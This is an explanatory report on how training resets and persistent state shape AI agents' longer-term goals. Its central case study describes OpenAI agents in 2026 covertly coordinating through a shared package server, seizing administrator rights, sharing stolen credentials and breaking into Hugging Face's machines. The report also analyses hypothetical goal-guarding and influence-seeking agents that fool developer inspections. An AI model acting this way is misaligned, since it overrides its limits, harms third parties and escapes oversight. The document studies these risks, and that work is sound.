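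When resets isolate episodes from each other, an agent gets no practice in acquiring things for use after an episode ends, but caring about that future also never reduces its reward. The agent could therefore finish training with no habit of saving keys but with a goal that gives it a reason to start. If episodes can affect each other, agents can practice finding and using what other runs leave behind, but this contact can also weaken the goals that would make them hoard.

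Resets can slightly favour goals confined to the episode, because having longer-term goals can lower an agent's reward. An agent that misunderstands the reset might spend turns hiding files for a successor that will never see them, and one that understands it may still waste some effort thinking about other episodes. But an agent that knows that nothing will survive the reset has no reason to hide files, so this pressure probably fades as agents become more capable. Resets therefore seem to do little to select against longer-term goals.

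### How likely each kind is

The post's lead author tentatively gives these probabilities for reward seekers in the near future:

| Kind of reward seeker | Probability |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, with goal-guarding | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, without goal-guarding | 20% |

The numbers apply only if the model is one of these three kinds of reward seeker. They don't measure the chance that a model seeks reward at all, and they aren't comparable with Carlsmith's estimate of about a 25% chance that training a capable, goal-directed model with standard methods would produce one that performs well largely as a strategy for gaining power.

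The author leans towards on-episode seekers mainly because near-future models probably won't be good at goal-guarding, their concept of self is probably easy to change, and their training will probably involve some interaction between episodes. On-episode and beyond-episode seekers already want the same thing, so a small change to the weights might be enough to turn one into the other. Beyond-episode seekers also face more temptation during training than agents with more exotic goals. An AI that wanted to fill the world with paperclips would know that it couldn't do so during training and might wait, but a beyond-episode seeker can cover for another run right away, and training can then penalize it.

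Other considerations favour beyond-episode seekers that guard their goals. They have a reason to pass developers' inspections, while an on-episode seeker's goal doesn't depend on being deployed. Any reward seeker also needs to understand how developers evaluate it, which is much of what goal-guarding requires.

If training is fully isolated, the reason about interaction, one of the three main reasons, no longer applies, and neither does the temptation to cover for another run. The author gives no separate numbers for that case, but the argument implies that the share of on-episode seekers would be smaller and that the difference would mainly be beyond-episode seekers that never had to guard their goals.

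### When contact rewards longer goals

The argument that contact selects against beyond-episode goals assumes that each run gets reward only for its own result. As a made-up example, suppose two runs each have a 50% chance of passing, and one can take a detour that lowers its own chance to 48% and raises the other's to 60%.

| Arrangement | Expected reward for helping | Expected reward for not helping | Effect on beyond-episode goals |
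|---|---|---|---|
| The runs are isolated | Helping is impossible | 0.50 | Little or none |
| The runs interact, and each is scored on its own result | 0.48 | 0.50 | Training selects against acting on them |
| The runs interact, and both get their average result | 0.54 | 0.50 | Training rewards acting on them |

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses a reward that resembles the last arrangement. One rollout can include several completions of a task, and its reward is the number of completions. An agent that gives up the first completion to make two later ones possible gets a reward of 2 instead of 1, so this training directly rewards effort that helps a later attempt.

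The researcher Alex Meinke makes a related objection to the idea that training with multiple agents will confine goals to the episode. Developers already train agents to hand parts of a task to copies of themselves and to continue after *compaction*, in which software replaces a long working history with a short summary. Both give an agent a reason to identify with other instances, because all the instances contribute to the same result. Meinke expects that this training is currently much more common than training in which agents have conflicting interests. The LessWrong post, by contrast, predicts that developers will reward agents for separate subtasks, since this gives more precise feedback on what each agent did.

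*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research on goals that training might favour, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one, even if they come from several transcripts. By this definition, agents working for a joint reward are in the same episode, and one that helps its copies is still an on-episode seeker. But it has learned to work for other instances, and it's unclear whether it would stop once they no longer shared a reward. For example, a note that helps it resume after context compaction is much like a note that helps next week's session.

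Separate rewards can also lead to bad outcomes, because GRPO rewards an attempt for harming the others in its group, just as it discourages sharing with them. If eight attempts each have a 50% chance of passing and one cuts the others' chances to 30%, the group's average falls from 0.50 to 0.325. That attempt still has a 50% chance of passing, but this is now well above average. Redwood Research notes that training would reinforce this behaviour if an attempt discovered it. The resulting agents might be less likely to cooperate against their developers, but they would have learned to attack other runs.

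Selection is also weak when helping other runs barely lowers the pass rate. If helping lowers it by 2 percentage points, it takes about 5,000 attempts of each kind before the difference is twice its standard error. Copying a password lowers the pass rate much less, so the effect is far harder to detect, as the earlier example showed. Contact between runs could therefore remove a tendency to spend half an episode on other runs but leave a tendency to save passwords for them almost unchanged.

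Accidental contact, such as the package server that OpenAI's agents shared in 2026, doesn't by itself change how developers assign reward. If each run still gets reward only for its own result, help that lowers the helper's own reward should become rarer. Such help could become more common if developers choose between checkpoints that keep their own memory stores, for the reasons given earlier.

### How little evidence there is

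These are mostly theoretical arguments, with very little direct evidence of what training does. The LessWrong post cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to exploit faulty rewards, then asked it to write instructions for a cheating detector. The model reasoned about how to weaken the detector subtly, although nobody would use the detector in that episode. Meinke appears to rely on the same experiment, and reads it as a sign that the model wanted future instances to get reward easily. The experiment shows that a model can act on an interest beyond its episode. But the researchers had deliberately trained this model to cheat, and they didn't compare isolated training with training in which episodes interact.

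On the other side, the LessWrong post reports that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single instance. Expressing concern is weak evidence of what a model would give up reward for.

A more direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks under the three arrangements in the table above. The experimenters would then give each copy lasting storage and a chance to give up some present reward to benefit a later run. If the argument about isolation is right, copies trained in isolation should do this more often than copies that interacted under separate rewards. The copies would need to start training with some interest in other episodes, though, or isolation would have nothing to preserve.

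### Other goals that training could favor

Redwood Research places reward seeking in a wider family of goals. Agents with these goals all aim at whatever leads training or developers to keep them. Some might focus on less than an episode, such as an agent that cares only about the return on its current action, meaning the reward that counts towards that action. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discount, every action has the same return, and this agent behaves like an on-episode seeker. If developers reward steps separately, as Farquhar and colleagues did, it might not look for a login at turn 10 that would help only at turn 40.

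An *influence seeker* aims to be the model used in deployment, and will give up reward for this. Resets don't discourage that, because developers choose which model to deploy after the episodes end. An influence seeker would also refuse the honest offers that expose on-episode seekers, because accepting could get it removed. If it saw a cloud key, it might leave it alone while anyone was likely to be watching, and copy it once it was confident that doing so would help it stay in place. Redwood Research worries that developers who keep removing the reward seekers they notice could end up with influence seekers they don't notice.

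### Whether a narrow goal stays narrow

An on-episode goal protects against hoarding only if the agent still thinks the episode ends when it did in training. Redwood Research points out that an agent might treat an entire deployment as one long episode. Suppose a company gives an agent a six-month job and a folder that persists throughout. If the agent expects a single reward at the end, saving a key in the first week can increase that reward, so the agent has the same reason to save the key as a beyond-episode seeker.

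Some agents might instead act as if they were in training, whatever the evidence. After training with resets, such an agent could ignore the key because it acts as if its folder might disappear. Training favours this somewhat, because an agent that wrongly thinks it is in deployment may neglect its reward. But the pressure is weak if training never looks as much like deployment as the real thing does. A folder full of last week's work is strong evidence that the agent isn't in an environment with resets, and an agent that considers this may give its other motives more weight. Those motives could be good, such as respect for its permissions, or bad, such as an interest in gathering resources.

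Persistent memory could also spread longer goals between runs. A run with a long-term aim has a reason to pass it on through notes, while an on-episode seeker has no reason to leave notes that keep later runs focused on the present episode. If each run independently has a 1% chance of leaving a note in a shared store that urges later runs to collect credentials, and nobody deletes these notes, there is a 63% chance that the store contains at least one after 100 runs. The LessWrong post suggests that such notes could turn on-episode seekers into beyond-episode ones after developers have finished most of their tests. Later runs might ignore the notes, and operators who read the store could remove them.

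## OpenAI's agents and a shared package server, May to July 2026

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's training system gave each agent run its own container. Many agents needed to install software packages, but OpenAI didn't want their containers to contact public package collections directly, so it ran an internal package server using a program called Artifactory. Many runs shared the same login. According to OpenAI, the server was supposed to limit the agents' contact with the outside world and make their work more reliable. But agents could also write files to the server. Deleting a container deleted every file in it, but not the files its agent had written to the server, which could last for weeks.

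### Notes left during training

The earliest known file that an agent wrote to the server dates from April 20. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents but had no internet access. It tried to make the server fetch the documents, failed, and left a file there by accident. OpenAI hadn't intended to give it an impossible task.

Another agent in training left the first known message on May 12. It needed a protein database file that its environment didn't contain, and guessed that an agent elsewhere might have a copy. Its note read: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agent's reasoning about whether such a note could work, which ends with "likely no".

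By May 13, other agents exploring the server had begun to find notes like this and add their own. The shared login let them read and write, so they didn't have to break into anything. By May 26, agents had used information from the notes and a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

OpenAI later searched its training records for similar cases. It found agents that had written notes into shared systems to extend their own memory or to test how a system worked. Other agents found these notes, inferred that they weren't alone, and sometimes began to collaborate there. So agents can start leaving notes without any interest in later runs, because saving them can earn reward within an agent's own episode. If nobody wipes the server, the next agent can read them too.

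An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that the team neither halted the work nor told its superiors. OpenAI acknowledges that the team saw the board but says the leaders who handled a later outage didn't know about it or understand its significance. The server stayed in use for about 40 more days, during which any reward that agents in training earned using the notes could change the model's weights.

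### Access that lasted

By late June, agents were passing on more than requests. This happened during ExploitGym, an evaluation in which OpenAI was testing models rather than training them. ExploitGym has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof.

On June 26, an agent working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights to the package server, and another agent used those rights to create a permanent account. Over the next eight days, agents kept control of the server and used it as a message board to share commands, results and credentials. A security alert on June 27 led OpenAI's responders to the evaluation, and they recognized that agents were using the server to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

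In the small model, the detour is worthwhile in the long run if s exceeds 6/7. The server ran for 54 days from the first message until OpenAI took it offline, and it was wiped once in that time. If each day counts as one task boundary, s is about 0.98. This is a rough estimate, but it is far above the threshold, even though the system's containers reset every time.

### What the rebuild cleared

The agents' activity overloaded the server on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day and revoked the agents' credentials, then started a new server on July 6. The company removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the route that agents had used to become administrators. The rebuild also erased the notes, which OpenAI describes as a side effect.

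Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents could no longer leave notes in the old way, but by the afternoon of July 8 they had found another way and set up a new message board. The agents that set it up ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed.

The rebuild had removed the notes and the agents' accounts, but it couldn't undo anything the model had learned. If training in May and June had made the model more likely to look for other agents and write to them, that tendency remained on July 8.

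It's harder to tell how much of the new board was due to training. Two staff members of METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying records from July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the main board to a single agent, which discovered that it could create entries on the server but at first made only test entries. Seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it used an entry to ask other agents for ideas. It didn't know that some agents had already started a smaller board elsewhere on the server.

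Agents that found the main board were also surprised. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". They don't seem to have remembered the earlier board. If training contributed at all, it more likely made them generally readier to search shared systems and treat other agents as partners. The May agents started a board without an earlier one to learn from, so the July agents might have done the same after different training. OpenAI could test this by giving the July tasks to a checkpoint from before May 12 and counting how often its agents start or join a board.

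On July 19, in a separate evaluation, agents based on a different internal model searched the server and regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left there. This model may have picked up similar habits in its own later-stage training, but it didn't need to learn anything from the earlier agents, because the material they left was still on the server.

| Date in 2026 | Setting | What agents left or found | What happened to it |
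|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Training | A request for a missing file | Other agents found such notes from May 13 and added their own |
| June 26 | Evaluation | Administrator rights and permanent accounts | OpenAI took the server offline on July 5 |
| July 8 | Evaluation | A new message board | OpenAI disabled the parts of the server that held messages on July 20 |
| July 10 | Evaluation | 14 working logins to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets | Agents shared them on the board and used some of them in an attack |
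| July 19 | Evaluation of a different model | Leftovers that restored administrator rights | OpenAI removed the agents' administrator accounts on July 20 |

### How work accumulated in July

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the new board. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

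Most agents in these evaluations never used the board. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and if that means 20,000 or more, at most 6% used it. METR selected its transcripts by searching for agents that had interacted with the board, so it has good evidence of what those agents did but can't tell how they differed from the rest.

Agents often started from work that another agent had done. About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent announced that it had the same task as the agent that had started the board, and a much larger budget. The older agent decided that the new one could take over and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent read that some of the code had already been inspected and decided not to repeat the work. It then divided research among hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on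 the board, and 9 out of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

Credentials spread the same way. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins on a public page and posted them. The next day, another run used a credential that an earlier run had extracted from Hugging Face's systems. By July 13, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories.

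Hugging Face revoked the agents' access to its systems on July 13. One of the remaining agents tried a login, found that it no longer worked, and told the others on the board, which could save later agents some work.

*An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, a forum post, quotes a Reuters report in which three unnamed people say an agent left instructions on OpenAI's systems, apparently for future versions of itself. If the report is right, leaving those instructions is a clearer case of acting for the future than asking for a missing file. But the post includes a request for more details, and it's easy to misread whom a note was for. An agent might address "other agents" without distinguishing between those running now and those that will run next month.

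### Resets during a run

Some of the July agents worked for several days, during which their containers occasionally reset. A reset also returned an agent's memory to an earlier point, but it didn't affect the board. METR randomly sampled 100 messages and tried to find when an agent wrote each one. Two came from a stretch of work that a reset had erased. The same agent had written both, and it later remarked in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them.

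Agents adapted to these resets by backing up their notes on the board, and one built a program that sent regular signals so that others could see when a container had reset. They also tried to predict the resets, mostly without success. One agent volunteered to trigger a reset, partly because others hoped resets could help them cheat. Its run ended shortly after the experiment, and the others warned each other not to try the same thing.

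A reset in the middle of a task makes outside storage useful before the task ends. An agent that loses three hours of work can continue from a copy saved elsewhere, and may pass the task as a result. If this happened in training, it would reinforce saving the copy, even if credit were confined to the episode. Developers who reset containers partway through long training tasks could teach agents to look for storage that the reset doesn't reach. METR saw the behavior only in evaluations, so there is no evidence that OpenAI's agents learned it this way.

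### What the agents wanted access for

The agents acquired resources beyond what their tasks required, including logins, control of servers and private data. On July 9 they also obtained access tokens for the package server that would last a year, many times longer than a run of several days. They later failed to use these tokens to gain administrator rights.

Most of the agents seem to have wanted these things to pass their test. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals and recorded every motive that appeared in their reasoning, so an agent could have several.

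| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting their target software reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify each agent's main motive. It classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand the grader and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or records, which leaves at most about 10% whose main aim was infrastructure or credentials. Two thirds still had a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, which fits the idea that access is useful for many goals. METR didn't have time to check the classification carefully. It says the model made mistakes in other parts of the analysis and often described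 agents' behavior too charitably. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation.

The agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags within hours, but they believed the grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed, and the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. In the small model, g was zero, but the agents thought it was positive. An agent's estimate of a resource's value can lead it to acquire the resource even when the estimate is wrong.

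### Giving things up for other runs

Some agents accepted a loss for the benefit of others. Several left programs that would send the board information about the grader after the agents submitted their own work. Their runs would be over by then, so they couldn't use the information themselves. One agent described this as altruistic. METR counted 351 messages of this kind. Other agents risked crashing their own runs in experiments that the group wanted.

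Of everything in the case, these acts come closest to an investment in later episodes, but many of the agents thought they had little to lose. The organizers looked for volunteers whose budgets were nearly exhausted, or who had already seen a flag in a way that they expected the grader to penalize. One agent with a large budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." In terms of the small model, it believed that c was close to zero. Another agent, which still expected to pass its own task, dropped a planned experiment after estimating that the experiment had a better than 20% chance of spoiling the agent's result and a less than 5% chance of helping.

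Pressure from other agents also mattered. An agent that had promised to take part in a risky experiment tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent reminded it of its promise and said the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent had reasoned earlier, "We should obey collective", which sounds more like following instructions than caring about reward in other episodes. So it isn't clear that these agents were beyond-episode reward seekers. They may have treated the whole board as one team working on one long task.

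OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access, credentials and information because these might be useful to the group. Acquiring resources for such a broad purpose caused problems that the small model leaves out. Agents overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause, and once triggered an unwanted action by posting under the wrong name. On July 13, some began signing important messages cryptographically so that others could tell who had sent them. This took more work, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a message without checking its signature.

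### Agents that refused

A few agents declined to take part in some or all of this. One recognized the activity at Hugging Face as malicious and decided to keep away from it. Another had a key that would have let it restart or delete the company's machines. It chose not to do either, but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected used the same name as the one that had found the first working Hugging Face logins. It apparently considered deceiving a person by email worse than breaking into a company's servers.

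Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many knew that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

This is weak support for the earlier hope that an agent might leave a useful credential alone because it objects to taking what it wasn't given. The agents often objected, but this seldom changed what they did. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for these tests, so agents with its usual instructions and monitoring might refuse more often.

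### Impossible tasks and long runs

There are four possible explanations for the agents' behavior, and more than one may be true. The agents had impossible tasks, they had a great deal of time, OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents, and training may have rewarded them for using shared systems.

Impossible tasks clearly mattered. None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task outside the group. The notes in May also came from agents that lacked something they needed.

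However, an agent that solves its task stops working and has no reason to ask for help, so we would expect unsolved tasks to make up most of the board even if difficulty didn't affect an agent's willingness to break rules. The tasks that were never solved also differ somewhat from those that are impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved through the intended flaw. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI's grader also accepted flags agents obtained in other ways.

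OpenAI reports that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. This could be because long reasoning leads agents to consider more drastic options, or because these agents had more chances to come across the board. Suppose, hypothetically, that every agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in each hour of work. An agent that works for five hours then has a 5% chance of finding it, and one that works for three days has a 51% chance. If both were equally inclined to join once they found it, the second would be about ten times as likely to take part.

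These two explanations predict well which agents reached the board, but they explain less well why agents gave so much away there. An agent with an impossible task has an obvious reason to ask others for help, but no obvious reason to spend its own time on their tasks.

### Training to collaborate

OpenAI believes the communication grew out of training to collaborate. For some tasks, it gives agents a tool for handing work to other agents and exchanging messages with them. Training was meant to make the internal research model more persistent and better at working in such groups. OpenAI believes the model generalized from the approved tool to improvised channels, and that training then reinforced their use.

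This fits what happened on the board. Agents divided up work, accepted assignments from strangers and handed over notes, all of which would be useful in a group with a shared result. METR looked for agents that took help without giving any and didn't notice any. But OpenAI says only that it believes this explanation, and reports no experiment that tests it. Such an experiment could train two copies of a model, one with the collaboration tool and one without, then give both the same hard tasks and a shared server. An OpenAI researcher made a similar suggestion to METR, but METR couldn't investigate it because training was outside the scope OpenAI had agreed to.

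### Could reward have taught agents to share?

An agent that gets credit only for what happens within its own episode can learn to ask other agents for things, as well as to read what they have left. If other agents are running at the same time, one can reply within minutes, and the agent that asked may then pass its task. A note like the one of May 12 could therefore earn reward for the agent that wrote it, although OpenAI doesn't say whether that agent ever got its file.

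Answering a request, by contrast, uses up the helper's turns, and under GRPO, helping another attempt at the same task also lowers the helper's score. An agent could benefit from answering only if others helped it in return before its episode ended.

In the July evaluations, agents shared far more than they asked for. METR counted about 19,000 questions and requests, compared with about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas and nearly 7,000 that reported results. These counts are approximate because they come from a simple text search, and some agents may have shared in the hope of getting something back. Even so, credit confined to the episode seems a poor explanation for this much sharing, and training in groups with a shared result is a better one.

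The trend during training is inconclusive. OpenAI examined one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat, while serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. This can happen if serious forms are rare. For example, if 100 in every 10,000 episodes involve unauthorized communication, the number of serious cases among them can rise from 1 to 10 without changing the overall rate. If training had rewarded agents just for using shared systems, we might expect all kinds of communication to become more common. The pattern fits better with training that rewarded the exchanges that helped agents pass, or with a model that became better at making its messages useful. As with the rise in probing, the evidence comes from OpenAI's own retrospective review of one training run.

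The agents' actions in July could not have changed the model that month, because evaluations don't update the weights. The logins, notes and assignments that accumulated during those days were persistent state, which agents learned about by reading the board. Anything the agents learned from reward came from the training runs of May and June. OpenAI is the only source of detailed evidence for those two months. METR reviewed almost nothing from before July 7, and it didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report, which it hadn't seen before publication. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of a short period in July.

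The July records could still have influenced later models if OpenAI had trained on them. A model that learned to imitate successful runs might also have picked up the sharing. OpenAI says it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it on July 25.

### Closing the gap between runs

OpenAI first tried to repair the server. Its changes in early July removed the shared login and closed the known routes to greater access, but the server still accepted some writes from agents in different runs. Agents used these writes to create a new board within a day of the evaluations restarting.

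After July 20, OpenAI cut research containers off from the package server and then removed the server from that system. It also moved all research runs into small virtual machines and, at first, blocked all their outgoing network traffic. In the longer term, it plans to require high-risk runs to use virtual machines with two independent layers of network restrictions, and to isolate, restrict or replace the supporting services that agents can still reach. OpenAI also plans to treat unauthorized coordination between runs as a possible trigger for an emergency response, and to train models to be more wary of messages from unverified sources.

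AI monitors that read agents' reasoning should catch some of what isolation misses. OpenAI wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But an alarm helps only if somebody acts on it, and the people who noticed the board in May and June let the work continue.

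The published plan focuses on keeping agents from using shared services to reach places they shouldn't. It deals less with whether something an agent leaves on such a service can reach the next run. For example, OpenAI still intends to let some runs use a shared service that stores copies of web pages. If one run's requests can change what another run sees there, agents may be able to pass messages through it.

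Blocking deliberate writes might not be enough to prevent this. The package server kept copies of whatever agents downloaded, so even installing a package left a trace, and some agents first realized that others were running when they noticed these copies. For a perfect reset, OpenAI would need to give each run its own copy of the service, or load all the packages in advance and prevent agents' requests from changing them. DeepSeek's read-only layers work in the second way, but they can't provide a package that nobody expected an agent to need. An agent that needs such a package has the same kind of problem as the agents that left the first notes in May.

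## Training that carries state from task to task on purpose

OpenAI wants to stop state from passing between runs, but other developers deliberately build such state into training. A deployed coding agent might work on one company's software for months, and it ought to find its way around faster in the tenth week than in the first. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, argues that ordinary training doesn't prepare agents for this because it has them solve every task from scratch. An agent that never meets the same environment twice gets no reward for writing down how that environment works. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues for letting deployed agents keep learning, adds that an agent in the real world can rarely reset its surroundings or return to an earlier situation.

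Robotics researchers tried to do without resets much earlier, because a person often has to reset a robot's surroundings by hand. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) alternated between two policies, one that attempts the task and one that is rewarded for restoring the starting position. For comparison, they trained a single policy without resets in a simulation where a robot catches a ball in a cup. Once that policy had caught the ball, it got the maximum reward by keeping it there, so it never practiced enough to learn the catch. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) had agents learn in one continuous lifetime. Agents in a static world often got stuck in its corners, but agents learned more easily if useful things started nearby or if other creatures moved around on their own.

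### Learning from a chain of tasks

Chen and colleagues train a model on chains of four tasks in the same environment. The agent attempts the first task knowing only the general instructions. It then reads the record of its attempt, including the reward, and writes a short note for its future self. The system adds this note to the instructions for the second task. After the second attempt, the agent rewrites the note, and the process repeats to the end of the chain, with only the note carrying over between tasks.

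The algorithm gives each attempt credit for its own reward and for those that follow. If a chain has S tasks, numbered from 0, and r is the reward for each, the return for the attempt at task j is

R_j = (r_j + r_{j+1} + … + r_{S−1}) / (S − j)

The note gets only a small direct reward, for having the right format. Its return is the average of that reward and the rewards for all later tasks, so a note scores well if the agent does well on those tasks.

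The algorithm runs eight chains with the same tasks and compares their returns at the same position. Suppose there are only two chains. In one, the agent fails the first task but discovers something that helps it pass the other three. In the other, it passes the first task and fails the rest. The returns for the first attempt are 0.75 and 0.25, which average 0.5. Training therefore strengthens what the agent did in the failed attempt and weakens what it did in the successful one. GRPO, applied to the first task alone, would do the opposite.

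This detailed credit seems to matter. In early experiments, Chen and colleagues gave each chain a single score, the sum of its rewards, and couldn't train the model effectively even on their simplest game. A single score also credits actions in the fourth task for success in the first, which they can't have influenced.

That game is a variation on FrozenLake, in which a player crosses a small grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In FrozenLake-Obscure, the four moves have meaningless labels, and each new environment shuffles which label means up, down, left or right. If three holes surround the starting square, a random first move lands in a hole three times out of four. But the labels keep their meaning throughout a chain, so an agent that works them out once can write them down. In one example, the model's note lists all four directions correctly and adds general advice about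 planning a safe path.

The results are for Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Task in the chain | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| First, with no note | 18% | 45% |
| Fourth, with the agent's own note | 28% | 76% |

Before training, the model did 10 percentage points better on the fourth task than on the first. After training, the gap was 31 points, so the model had learned to use its notes better as well as to play better in general. Chen and colleagues compare the trained model with its untrained version rather than with a model trained on single tasks, so we can't tell whether it gave up some success on the first task to learn more for later ones. A model would have to do this to acquire a resource that helps with later tasks but reduces its success on the current one.

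### Transfer to other tasks

The improvement carried over to larger maps and to chains of eight tasks. The model trained only on FrozenLake-Obscure also got better at a game about combining elements by hidden recipes and at simulated file handling on the command line.

The command-line result is harder to interpret. The model did better overall, but no better on later tasks in a chain than on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that the tasks in each chain had too little in common for notes to help. When the model repeated the same task, its later attempts did improve. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning to keep good notes may also have helped the model keep track of its work within an attempt, but caution that the cause is uncertain.

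They also trained a 27-billion-parameter model on simulated science and engineering problems, and it came close to Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in the comparison. In one problem, the model had to find low-cost routes across a grid with hidden costs. Before training, it did worse on later tasks than on the first, apparently because the partial map and its own notes confused it. The model had to learn to use lasting notes before they helped.

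### State that leaks because resets are slow

Researchers at Huawei let state persist mainly for practical reasons. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) describes their system, which trains agents to operate cloud-hosted Android phones by looking at screenshots and tapping, typing or scrolling. Restoring a phone to a pristine condition takes several minutes, which is too slow to do after every attempt, so the system returns to the home screen and starts the next task. Files and copied text from one episode can therefore remain in the next.

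Changed settings presumably stay too. One of the training tasks is to turn on the phone's dark theme, and if the last attempt left it on, the task is already done. Beechey and colleagues therefore fully reset the phones from time to time so that leftovers don't make a small set of tasks trivial. Some changes survive even a full reset. Another task is to follow an account on the social network X, and wiping the phone doesn't unfollow it. Beechey and colleagues regard some of these leftovers as useful, because agents will have to cope with them on real phones.

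PPO, the system's training algorithm, credits each action only with rewards from the same task, which lasts at most 32 steps. If a crash cuts an attempt short, the system counts the remaining reward as zero, which led to faster learning than using PPO's estimate of that reward.

An agent could therefore learn to check whether the dark theme is already on, but training gives no credit to the earlier attempt that left it on. A missed cleanup likewise lets state carry over between episodes while training assigns credit only within each one.

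### Knowledge and access

Whether persistent training removes the protection that resets gave depends on what the agent carries forward. In the FrozenLake chains, it carries a text note, which could just as easily contain a password. The agent is instructed to record facts about the environment that were hidden at first, and a working password fits that description. Chen and colleagues penalize long notes, but a password takes up only one line.

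However, none of their environments contains a password to find. The command-line tasks come closest, since some involve copying files to or from a remote server, but the connection to that server is already set up. The experiments therefore show that training can reward an agent for accumulating knowledge, but it is an extrapolation to say that training would also reward accumulating access.

It is plausible, because the algorithm adds up rewards regardless of what produced them. But developers may have trained a model to leave other people's passwords alone, whereas nobody trains a model to avoid noting which button means "up". A password can also expire, so its survival probability may be lower than that of a fact about the environment.

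Access can pass from one run to another, as it did at OpenAI on July 19. Signing-key material left by earlier agents restored administrator rights that day, according to Axios, but there is no evidence that training had rewarded those agents for leaving it.

What the agent carries also has to help it. Chen and colleagues warn that if an agent can get the maximum reward on each task from scratch, training on chains may teach it nothing beyond what ordinary training does. Developers could use this by giving the agent all the access it needs at the start of each task. A login saved from an earlier task would then add nothing, so g would be zero in the small model. The agent could still learn to carry facts forward, because those would still help.

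### Who can use what an agent saves

In the FrozenLake chains, each run reads only its own notes. If one of eight runs gives up its first task to learn something useful, only that run benefits later, so its return is higher than the others' and training reinforces that choice.

*Complementary RL* (Muhtar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), another Alibaba project, uses a store shared by hundreds of parallel runs. One model, the actor, attempts the tasks. A second model, the writer, reads the record of each finished attempt, then adds an entry to the store, revises an old one or does nothing. Later attempts begin with a relevant entry. The actor is rewarded only for its own result, while the writer gets +1 if the attempt that used its entry succeeds and −1 if it fails. The method improved performance on single types of task by 10% compared with training that didn't use past experience.

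An actor gets no advantage from making a detour to add to the store, because every other run can use what it finds, much as in context swapping. But the actor and the writer together might still accumulate access without either giving up anything for the future. Suppose the actor finds a login that helps it finish its current task, and ordinary credit within the episode reinforces finding it. The writer then reads the record and saves the login, which lowers nobody's reward, and the writer is rewarded when a later attempt succeeds with that entry.

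*Evolving-RL* (2026) also scores saved skills by how much they help with later tasks, but it trains the skill writer and the task solver together. If both share the same weights, rewarding the model for saving useful logins could make it more inclined to look for them, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### How far credit reaches

The length of the credit span largely determines which acquisitions training can teach. In the earlier example of a login that never expires, the detour loses 30 percentage points on one task and gains 5 on each later one. This is a net gain only in chains of at least eight tasks, so training on chains of four would not teach it.

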